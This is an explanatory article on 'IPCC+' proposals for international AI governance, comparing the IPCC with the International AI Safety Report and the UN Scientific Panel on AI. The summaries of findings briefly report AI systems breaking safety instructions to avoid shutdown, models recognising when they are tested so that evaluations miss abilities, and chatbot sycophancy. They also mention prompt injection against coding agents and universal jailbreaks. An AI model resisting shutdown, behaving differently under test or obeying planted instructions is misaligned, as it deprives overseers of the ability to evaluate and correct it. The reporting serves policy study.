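# The "IPCC+" model of international AI governance and the dispute over what to add

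## How the IPCC works and what "IPCC+" means

"IPCC+" is shorthand for a proposed type of international institution for artificial intelligence (AI). Its core would be scientific assessment modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations (UN) body that gathers published climate research into reports that governments accept as a shared basis for decisions. The plus sign stands for some further function added to that assessment.

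AI already has assessments of broadly this kind. Forty experts serve on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI under a 2025 resolution of the UN General Assembly, and a separate group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report. People often compare the UN panel to the IPCC, according to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025). The dispute is therefore about what the world needs in addition to a scientific panel on AI. Some people think good reports are enough. Others want a forum for governments, a testing programme, common standards, inspectors, or help for countries that have no advanced AI of their own.

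### Who runs the IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to assess climate research, which in this field means reading thousands of published papers and judging what they show when taken together. The IPCC does no new research and does not monitor the climate.

The "panel" consists of 195 governments, whose representatives meet in plenary at least once a year. According to the IPCC, they decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme, and the scope and outline of each report. Consensus here means that the chair does not settle disputes by counting votes. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hannah Hughes drew on research since 2008 to advise the designers of a similar panel on antimicrobial resistance. She notes that the plenary has to accommodate every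 strongly held objection from a government. If it cannot, the rules allow it to explain the differing views and record them on request.

Governments also elect the bureau, the experts who lead the scientific work for one cycle of reports. The bureau includes the IPCC's chair and the co-chairs of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or cutting emissions. Each group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Hughes counts only 15 people in the Geneva secretariat, plus a support unit of five to ten for each working group. The government of the developed-country co-chair pays for that unit, and Hughes found that, as a result, the research networks of that co-chair's institution have tended to dominate the report.

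### From outline to approved report

Work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where nominated experts draft an outline. The plenary then decides whether to go ahead with the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments, observer organisations and bureau members draw up lists of possible authors, but the bureau of the working group makes the selection. It may also choose people who are on no list. Under the IPCC's formal procedures (2018), the team should reflect a range of views, regions and genders, combine people with and without IPCC experience, and include at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. Authors are unpaid.

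IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. They may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality themselves. Where experts disagree and each view has significant support, the authors have to describe each view and the arguments for it. They use a fixed vocabulary to show how confident they are in a finding, based on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature.

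Three rounds of review follow:

- Experts comment on the first draft of the full report, normally over eight weeks. They nominate themselves, and the IPCC admits them on the basis of relevant expertise.
- Experts and governments comment at the same time on a second draft and on the first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version meant for officials. This round lasts at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single combined set of comments.
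- Governments alone send written comments on the final draft of the summary.

Each chapter has at least two review editors, whose job is to make sure the authors deal with every comment. The IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' responses once the report is complete.

In the last step, which sets the IPCC apart from an ordinary expert panel, delegates and authors go through the Summary for Policymakers together, line by line, until the governments agree on the wording. The authors are there to keep each change consistent with the underlying chapters. According to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, they decide whether a government's proposed amendment is scientifically correct. This guards against false statements better than it guards against omissions, because a summary can lose a true sentence and still contain no error.

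Governments review the long chapters less closely than the summary. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, which according to the IPCC (2024) means the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover must state that governments did not approve the contents in detail. After acceptance, the authors may make substantive changes only to bring the chapters into line with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. Wording that delegates settle in the summary can therefore change the science chapters.

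Each cycle ends with a Synthesis Report that combines the working groups' findings. Delegates approve its summary line by line and review the longer text roughly a page at a time. The procedures allow five to seven working days for this.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years. The sixth took longer, with governments electing its bureau in 2015 and adopting its Synthesis Report in March 2023. This long cycle allows a scale of review that few other documents receive. The UN's AI panel has to report every year, so it cannot simply copy the IPCC's procedure.

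### Advice on one side, negotiation on the other

The IPCC describes its reports as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Authors may describe how the climate would respond to different levels of emissions and what various responses would involve, but they may not tell governments which response to choose. For example, the 2018 special report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* concluded that the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C, but only through "unprecedented" changes in all aspects of society. It left governments to decide whether to make those changes.

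The boundary between science and policy is harder to maintain than the slogan suggests. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve author meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews during the sixth assessment cycle. They argue that IPCC authors have to work out the boundary in practice. They add that, as warming has continued, the science has become clear about which actions are now imperative, so a plain statement of the evidence comes close to advice.

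States negotiate targets and money outside the IPCC, under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty they agreed in 1992, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which builds on it. The IPCC supplies the scientific basis for those talks but is not a party to them.

This separation was not part of the original design. Hughes recounts that the 1988 mandate asked the IPCC for recommendations as well as science, including elements for a possible climate convention. After the first report, in 1990, the General Assembly gave the treaty work to a new negotiating committee and left the IPCC with assessment. Governments had separated the two functions within two years. Anyone who wants to combine assessment with another function for AI has to account for that precedent, although it does not show that the IPCC could never have kept both.

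The 1990 report is also the best-known case of an assessment that shaped negotiations. It gave governments a common account of the problem, which they used as the basis for the talks that produced the 1992 treaty. In Hughes's clearest example of a finding that influenced negotiations, IPCC reports identified carbon dioxide and methane as greenhouse gases that called for collective targets, so negotiators knew which gases to set targets for. The parties to the climate treaty also influence what the IPCC assesses. It wrote the 2018 report on 1.5°C because they invited it to.

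O'Reilly and colleagues say only that the reports "helped lead to" the treaty, and they call a shared scientific account a necessary but not sufficient basis for political agreement. They note that emissions policy has lagged well behind the findings. The gap between findings and policy is wider at the outset for AI because no treaty of comparable reach exists for a panel's findings to feed into, and much of the demand for a "plus" comes from this gap.

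### When governments hold up the work

IPCC reports have standing because virtually every state adopts the same text, but this also allows virtually any state to delay them. Hughes notes that governments have reworded and removed passages during line-by-line approval, and that accounts of this have reached the press. In 1995, for example, the Global Climate Coalition, a US-based industry group, worked alongside the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in what looked to observers like an effort to slow the session. The IPCC then limited outside organisations' ability to intervene during approval.

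Governments are now disputing a more basic matter, which is when the next reports will come out. The seventh cycle began in July 2023. Since January 2024 governments have failed at six sessions in a row to agree on dates for the three working group reports. Many of them want all three in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", the formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends at a climate summit late that year. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa named India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake.

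Both camps appeal to fairness, and both include poor countries. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) records the arguments at a closed meeting in Lima. Kenya called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer", because back-to-back reviews fall hardest on countries with few officials to do them. India argued that the stocktake is outside the IPCC and that no IPCC rule obliges the panel to meet the stocktake's deadline. Small island states replied that they could not wait for the science, and the Gambia warned that a longer cycle would weaken both climate ambition and finance for developing countries.

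Nearly three years of meetings have not settled the schedule, although the positions are only ten months apart. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, listed the four schedules that remained after the Addis Ababa talks. The fastest would deliver the last working group report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. The objection to hurrying has some force, because the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028, and under all four schedules only the Working Group I report would be out by then. The other reports could still reach ministers before the closing summit.

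The argument then spread to the budget. In Lima, Saudi Arabia objected even to taking note of forecast spending for later years, arguing that this would prejudge the timeline. The IPCC's finances were already weak. Voluntary contributions had been falling, and Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported significant pressure on the budget after the United States withdrew. The October session ended without a 2027 budget, and without one the secretariat could not have spent its existing funds on author meetings or plenary sessions.

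Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027. They postponed the decision on the timeline again, to a session in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that the chair, Jim Skea, called the outcome a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part online, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. In its press release, the IPCC presented the result as allowing work to continue on all planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called that account "optimistic" and even "misleading".

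*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists scientific rigour, gaps in the evidence and time for national coordination among the slower camp's reasons. Some of these are ordinary administrative concerns, so the dispute is not all sabotage. But under the consensus rule, an honest objection has the same effect as a tactical one. An AI panel that adopted the rule would have the same weakness, in a field where ten months is a long time.

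### What "IPCC+" means

"IPCC+" is loose shorthand for an IPCC-style assessment of AI combined with at least one further institutional function. It has no settled definition and isn't tied to a single proposal. One supporter of an "IPCC+ for AI" may want a regular meeting of ministers, while another wants a corps of inspectors. People also mean different things by "IPCC-style". Some include approval by governments, while others mean only a respected panel of experts that reviews the evidence.

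Two surveys from 2023 organize the options. *International AI Institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, reviews the literature and sorts proposed institutions by function into seven models, only one of which is scientific consensus-building, with the IPCC as the familiar example. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlines four bodies with different tasks. One, the Commission on Frontier AI, would build expert consensus on the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. Both surveys appeared before the UN created its panel, so they treat the scientific body as something still to be built.

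The table compares the two surveys with the possible additions. The match is approximate, and one body in Ho and colleagues' scheme appears twice because it sets standards and might also monitor compliance.

| Function | Model in Maas and Villalobos | Body in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The core: scientific assessment | Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI |
| A role for governments | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | No separate body |
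| Incident reports, model testing and joint research | International joint research | AI Safety Project |
| Common standards and certification | Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Verification, enforcement and crisis powers | Enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Access and capacity for countries without frontier AI | Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative |

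The additions from a role for governments down to enforcement ask states to give up progressively more: first time and attention, then information, and finally some freedom of action. Access and capacity instead offer something to states with little frontier AI to regulate, and may give them a reason to take part in the rest.

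## The two international assessments of AI that already exist

Two groups of experts already assess AI for governments, and both borrowed from the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit and focuses on the risks of the most capable systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) started work in 2026 and looks at both benefits and risks across most areas of life. Governments helped set up both, but they do not approve the text of either.

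### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed there to develop an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for an AI summit. The team also issues shorter updates between editions, such as Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) on technical safeguards and risk management.

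Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, described the project in a panel discussion as an attempt at an IPCC report for AI (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). Its purpose is similar to the IPCC's, but its procedure is much lighter. More than 30 people write the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that outside specialists comment on early drafts, and that a consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. The company reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses.

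Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one adviser, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The nominating countries include China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

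Advisers give "technical feedback only", such as pointing out an error or arguing that a passage goes beyond the evidence. The writers have "full discretion" over the content and decide whether to change it. Governments have no session at which they could block a sentence. This makes an annual report feasible, but it also means no government has endorsed the findings, so one that dislikes them can ignore them without contradicting itself.

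Companies and government nominees commented on drafts of the first edition, but neither had control over its content. The UK government, whose AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Bengio's research institute in Montreal, went too far when it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026 the team dropped these and kept to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It did this partly to complement the UN Scientific Panel, which covers the broader concerns.

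The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. Its starting point is what the writers call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The main conclusions were:

- Capabilities had risen fast but unevenly. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems still made mistakes when counting objects in a picture.
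- Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. However, models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.
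- AI had not affected overall employment, although demand for early-career workers had fallen in some exposed occupations, such as writing.
- Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were voluntary.

As one measure of progress on safeguards, Clare cited the time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to give harmful answers across many topics. That time rose from minutes at the start of 2025 to seven to ten hours with the latest models.

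Some of these findings soon became outdated. The UN Scientific Panel later cited an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. That means roughly two or three doublings between annual editions, which is a good reason for the shorter updates.

### How the UN Scientific Panel came about

According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the idea for the Panel came from a group of experts who advised the UN Secretary-General on AI. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where states and other groups discuss AI.

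Negotiating the details took almost another year. The result was resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Its main terms are:

- The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
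- Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- The Panel assesses existing research and produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. It presents this report at the Global Dialogue.
- Its work excludes military uses of AI.
- Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures up to date.

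The Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call and recommended 40 candidates. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports more than 2,600 applications. Governments could nominate candidates, but they voted only on the complete list.

That vote, on 12 February 2026, was 117 in favour and two against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for a recorded vote. The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

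The US position had little support. According to the Inquirer, American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because Russia had nominated an expert who, Ukraine said, had a managing role at a state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained. The United Kingdom voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

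The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, although the United States voted against the panel. Some members work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft.

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both international assessments. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites several times. Because of these overlaps, agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

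The members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide sooner whether to continue the Panel's mandate, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. At the United Nations press conference for the launch, Ressa said the members had written the text in about a month and a half, with figures through May.

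The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) sets out findings in seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

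The Panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share.

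Control of AI is concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages, which can be dangerous. Translation software has translated a sentence in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, as "You have been given intravenous insecticides" when the drugs were antibiotics.

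The Panel considers the benefits real but dependent on how people use AI. One of its best examples is an experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, a harm that the tutoring version reduced.

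Evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but part of the gap could come from whom the researchers studied, since the US figure covers a narrow age group.

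On security, the Panel reports that attackers can hijack popular AI coding agents by planting instructions in the documentation or code that the agents read, with success rates as high as 84%. It also describes how Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found old flaws in widely used software. With the help of such models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

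The Panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also discussed the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues describe harm from acting too early as well as from waiting. The UN Panel focused on the danger that evidence will arrive too late, and said much less about the harm a premature rule could do.

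### How the Panel expresses uncertainty

Unlike the IPCC, the UN Scientific Panel has no fixed vocabulary for confidence. Instead, it gives ranges, sets conflicting studies side by side and lists areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include how AI affects economy-wide productivity and the labour market, and how far it helps people outside governments to make biological weapons. The economic forecasts it cites run from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

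This shows readers which subjects are uncertain, but is less helpful for judging individual claims. For instance, the Panel cites a single paper for its claim that AI tools "improved human-wildlife conflict monitoring by 65%", but states it as plainly as it does well-established facts.

The members' level of agreement is also hard to judge. Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", but the report claims only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point.

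Some errors suggest haste. The executive summary states that AI-run laboratories have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold, but the body of the report refers to a tenfold increase in data throughput, which is not the same as faster discovery. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940 and the claim applies only to the United States. The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow but likely to catch such mistakes.

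### Annual reports and thematic briefs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes its annual report for a fixed audience and date. The next one will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel also writes thematic briefs, which are shorter pieces on one subject, choosing their subjects and timing itself. It issued one brief in September 2026 and has proposed others on subjects including child safety, the environment, financial markets and whether existing governance measures work.

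The briefs let the Panel respond to events between annual reports, much as the Key Updates do for the International AI Safety Report. The table compares both bodies with the IPCC.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments, with hundreds of volunteer scientists as authors | A chair and more than 30 writers, with advisers from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
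| Mandate | Assess research on climate change | Assess the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Cycle | Six to seven years or longer | About one year, with updates in between | One year, with thematic briefs |
| Review | One round for experts, one for experts and governments, one for governments alone | Outside specialists, then advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society | Members worked out the preliminary report among themselves; wider consultation is to follow |
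| Government approval | Line by line for the Summary for Policymakers | None | None for the text; the General Assembly appoints the members |
| Access to unpublished data | No special access | No special access | No special access |
| Recommendations | None | None | None |

The lack of special access matters more for AI than for climate, because climate scientists publish most of the evidence the IPCC needs, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI is internal to the companies that build it.

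### Criticisms of the preliminary report

Within about two weeks of publication, researchers had criticised both the Panel's account of AI and its independence.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI and traces how official definitions have changed. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the reference to design in its AI Act of 2024. The UN panel's definition, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", mentions neither objectives nor designers.

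Salvaggio argues that this wording hides who is responsible for harm. His best example is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He replies that companies trained the models in ways that strengthened this habit, and that executives then chose to release them. A regulator who thinks chatbots picked up sycophancy by themselves may overlook the training method and the business model behind it.

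The criticism of the wording is fair, but the claim that the Panel erases human responsibility goes too far. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the Panel blames "design and deployment decisions" for harm. The Panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. At the launch, before Salvaggio's article appeared, Bengio similarly said that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that society can change.

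The other main criticism is about trust. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the Panel has not shown how it protects itself from companies and states. Virginia Dignum is not opposed to the idea of the Panel, since she served on the advisory group that recommended creating it.

Tucker and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns funding and members' interests. The report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but it does not give the amounts or any conditions. It also contains no declarations of members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they think the public should be able to check.

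The Panel does have some protections. Members have pledged not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on matters of substance. The 2025 resolution also requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and Tucker and colleagues would like the Panel to be similarly open.

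They also accuse the Panel of inconsistency, because it warns against relying on developers' own tests but then uses evidence from developers or groups close to them. This is true of the passage on Mythos, which relies heavily on Anthropic's account, but less true of the estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, which comes from METR, an independent evaluator.

Two further complaints are weaker. Tucker and colleagues think that the Panel neglects the everyday harms of existing systems in favour of catastrophic risk, in line with the interests of some prominent members. But two of the seven domains deal mainly with rights, democracy, culture and children, and the economic domain is largely about who gains and who loses. Tucker and colleagues also say that the Panel dismisses existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act, as unfit for frontier models. The Panel calls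 current measures fragmented, but it also writes that "most instruments needed already exist". The critics' complaint that the Panel never explains how it chose and ranked its topics is stronger.

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals. Three are for the Panel, which should publish its method for reaching conclusions, release records of its deliberations, and show where members disagree, using graded terms for confidence. The other two are for states and the UN Secretariat, which should set up a conflict-of-interest committee, and should both pool donations and separate the scientific work from the UN office that runs the secretariat. The Panel needs no government's permission for the first three, so it could adopt them before its 2027 report.

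## The case for assessment alone, and the objections

Both existing assessments of AI report findings and leave the decisions to governments. Some people think an international scientific body should only ever do this, because with any further function it would lose the trust that makes its findings useful. Two texts published in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, set out this position.

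### The 2023 proposal

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in their 2023 *Financial Times* article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. The panel would regularly report on which AI systems exist, what they can do, what risks they pose and how they might develop over the next three years.

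Eight days later the two men published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), a list of design principles written with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ian Bremmer, Jason Matheny, Philip Zelikow and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Cuéllar then led, hosts the text.

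Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Politicians cannot manage AI well until they understand what they are regulating, and at present they do not.
2. They need to get that understanding from a source that governments, companies and the public all trust.
3. People trust an assessor that has no stake in the answer.
4. An assessor that does its own research or proposes policies acquires a stake, because it then has results or policies of its own to defend.
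5. The panel should therefore judge other people's evidence, and leave research and policy to other bodies.

Suleyman and Schmidt assert the fourth step more than they defend it, writing that conflicts of interest "inevitably come with a more active role". The claim is more convincing for policy than for research. A body that has recommended a rule has a reason to play down evidence that the rule failed. It may also favour its own result when it has tested an AI model, but anyone else with access to the model can repeat the test.

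A body that stays out of research and policy can still have other conflicts of interest. The UN Scientific Panel does neither, yet four of its 40 members have primary jobs at big US technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Salvaggio argues that the Panel's attempt at neutrality is itself political, because the definition it chose keeps the developers out of view.

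The two 2023 texts differ in how strictly they would limit the proposed body to assessment. The article rules out primary research altogether. Suleyman and colleagues wrote that IPAIS would be a purely fact-finding exercise "initially", and that success "could pave the way for further cooperation". They also wrote that it would help produce metrics where none existed, which is close to research.

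They also expected IPAIS to work alongside national safety institutes that do their own model testing. Their argument is about what one institution should do, so a reader can accept all five steps and still want a different body to provide inspectors or common standards.

The proposed panel also differs from the IPCC, which governments run and whose summaries they approve. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists to run the panel instead of diplomats or political appointees, and wrongly wrote that the IPCC worked this way. They proposed the scientific half of the IPCC without the intergovernmental half, which is close to what the UN later built, although the UN Scientific Panel covers much more than safety.

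### Why the UN Scientific Panel gives no recommendations

At the United Nations press conference in July 2026, reporters repeatedly asked the Panel's co-chairs why they had not given advice. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release.

Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence. He said that the truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences, meaning what people value and want. Maria Ressa made the more practical argument that a report without prescriptions is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Governments could do the prescribing at the Global Dialogue.

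Bengio's example of distortion was the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. But the IPCC makes no recommendations either, and governments wrangle over its summaries because they have to approve the wording. The example is therefore a better argument for keeping governments away from the text than for refusing to make recommendations.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing and explaining, and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had created a separate forum for policy, and that scientists remain free to campaign as individuals, as he and Ressa both do. His reply makes clear who may give advice, but it gives no reason to expect that governments will act on the findings.

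The reporter also asked whether the Panel could at least warn where a particular path would lead. Bengio's distinction allows this, because "If governments do A, B will probably follow" expresses no preference. The IPCC makes such statements about emissions.

The Panel has not always followed its own rule. The United Nations preliminary report contains the sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which reads as a recommendation. At the press conference, Ressa said that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the systems that manipulate people instead of policing individual pieces of content. Many readers will agree with both statements, but a government that disagrees could fairly say that the Panel has taken a side.

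### Reports are slow

Most people who want a "plus" accept that a neutral panel is useful, but doubt that it is enough. One reason is the speed of AI progress. The UN Scientific Panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four to seven months.

If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table shows this factor for three intervals between reports.

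| Interval | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 years | about 10 doublings (1,250-fold) | 18 doublings (262,000-fold) |

If agents can do one-hour tasks when a panel finishes its annual report, they could do tasks of 3.3 to 8 hours by the next report. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, the length of the tasks would grow from one hour to between seven months and more than a century of full-time human work.

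These numbers illustrate the mismatch between a long cycle and a fast-moving subject, and are not a forecast. METR, which made the estimate, warns that its confidence intervals are very wide and that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. As of a January update, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had also become harder to measure. Bengio said at the press conference that developers' progress could stall as early as the following month, although he saw no evidence that it had.

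Setting up an institution also takes time. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to produce its first report. It adds that some people in the industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. The UN was quicker this time. The Panel's preliminary report came 22 months after the Global Digital Compact.

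Thematic briefs can fill some of the gap between annual reports, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny. A panel could also update its reports when the evidence changes, rather than only on a fixed schedule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who generally agreed that risk models should be updated this way, for example when a much more capable system is released or a new kind of attack appears. They thought a fixed calendar alone would lead to too few updates when things move fast and wasted work when they do not.

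Findings also age at different rates. A benchmark score may be out of date within months, but the finding that companies design the safety tests for their own models stays true until someone changes that arrangement. The objection that assessments are too slow is therefore very strong against a six-year cycle and much weaker against an annual one with updates.

### Companies hold much of the evidence

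A faster panel could still assess only the information it has access to. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a conflict between rigour and relevance, because rigour calls for peer-reviewed research and this excludes the most current information, which belongs to AI companies.

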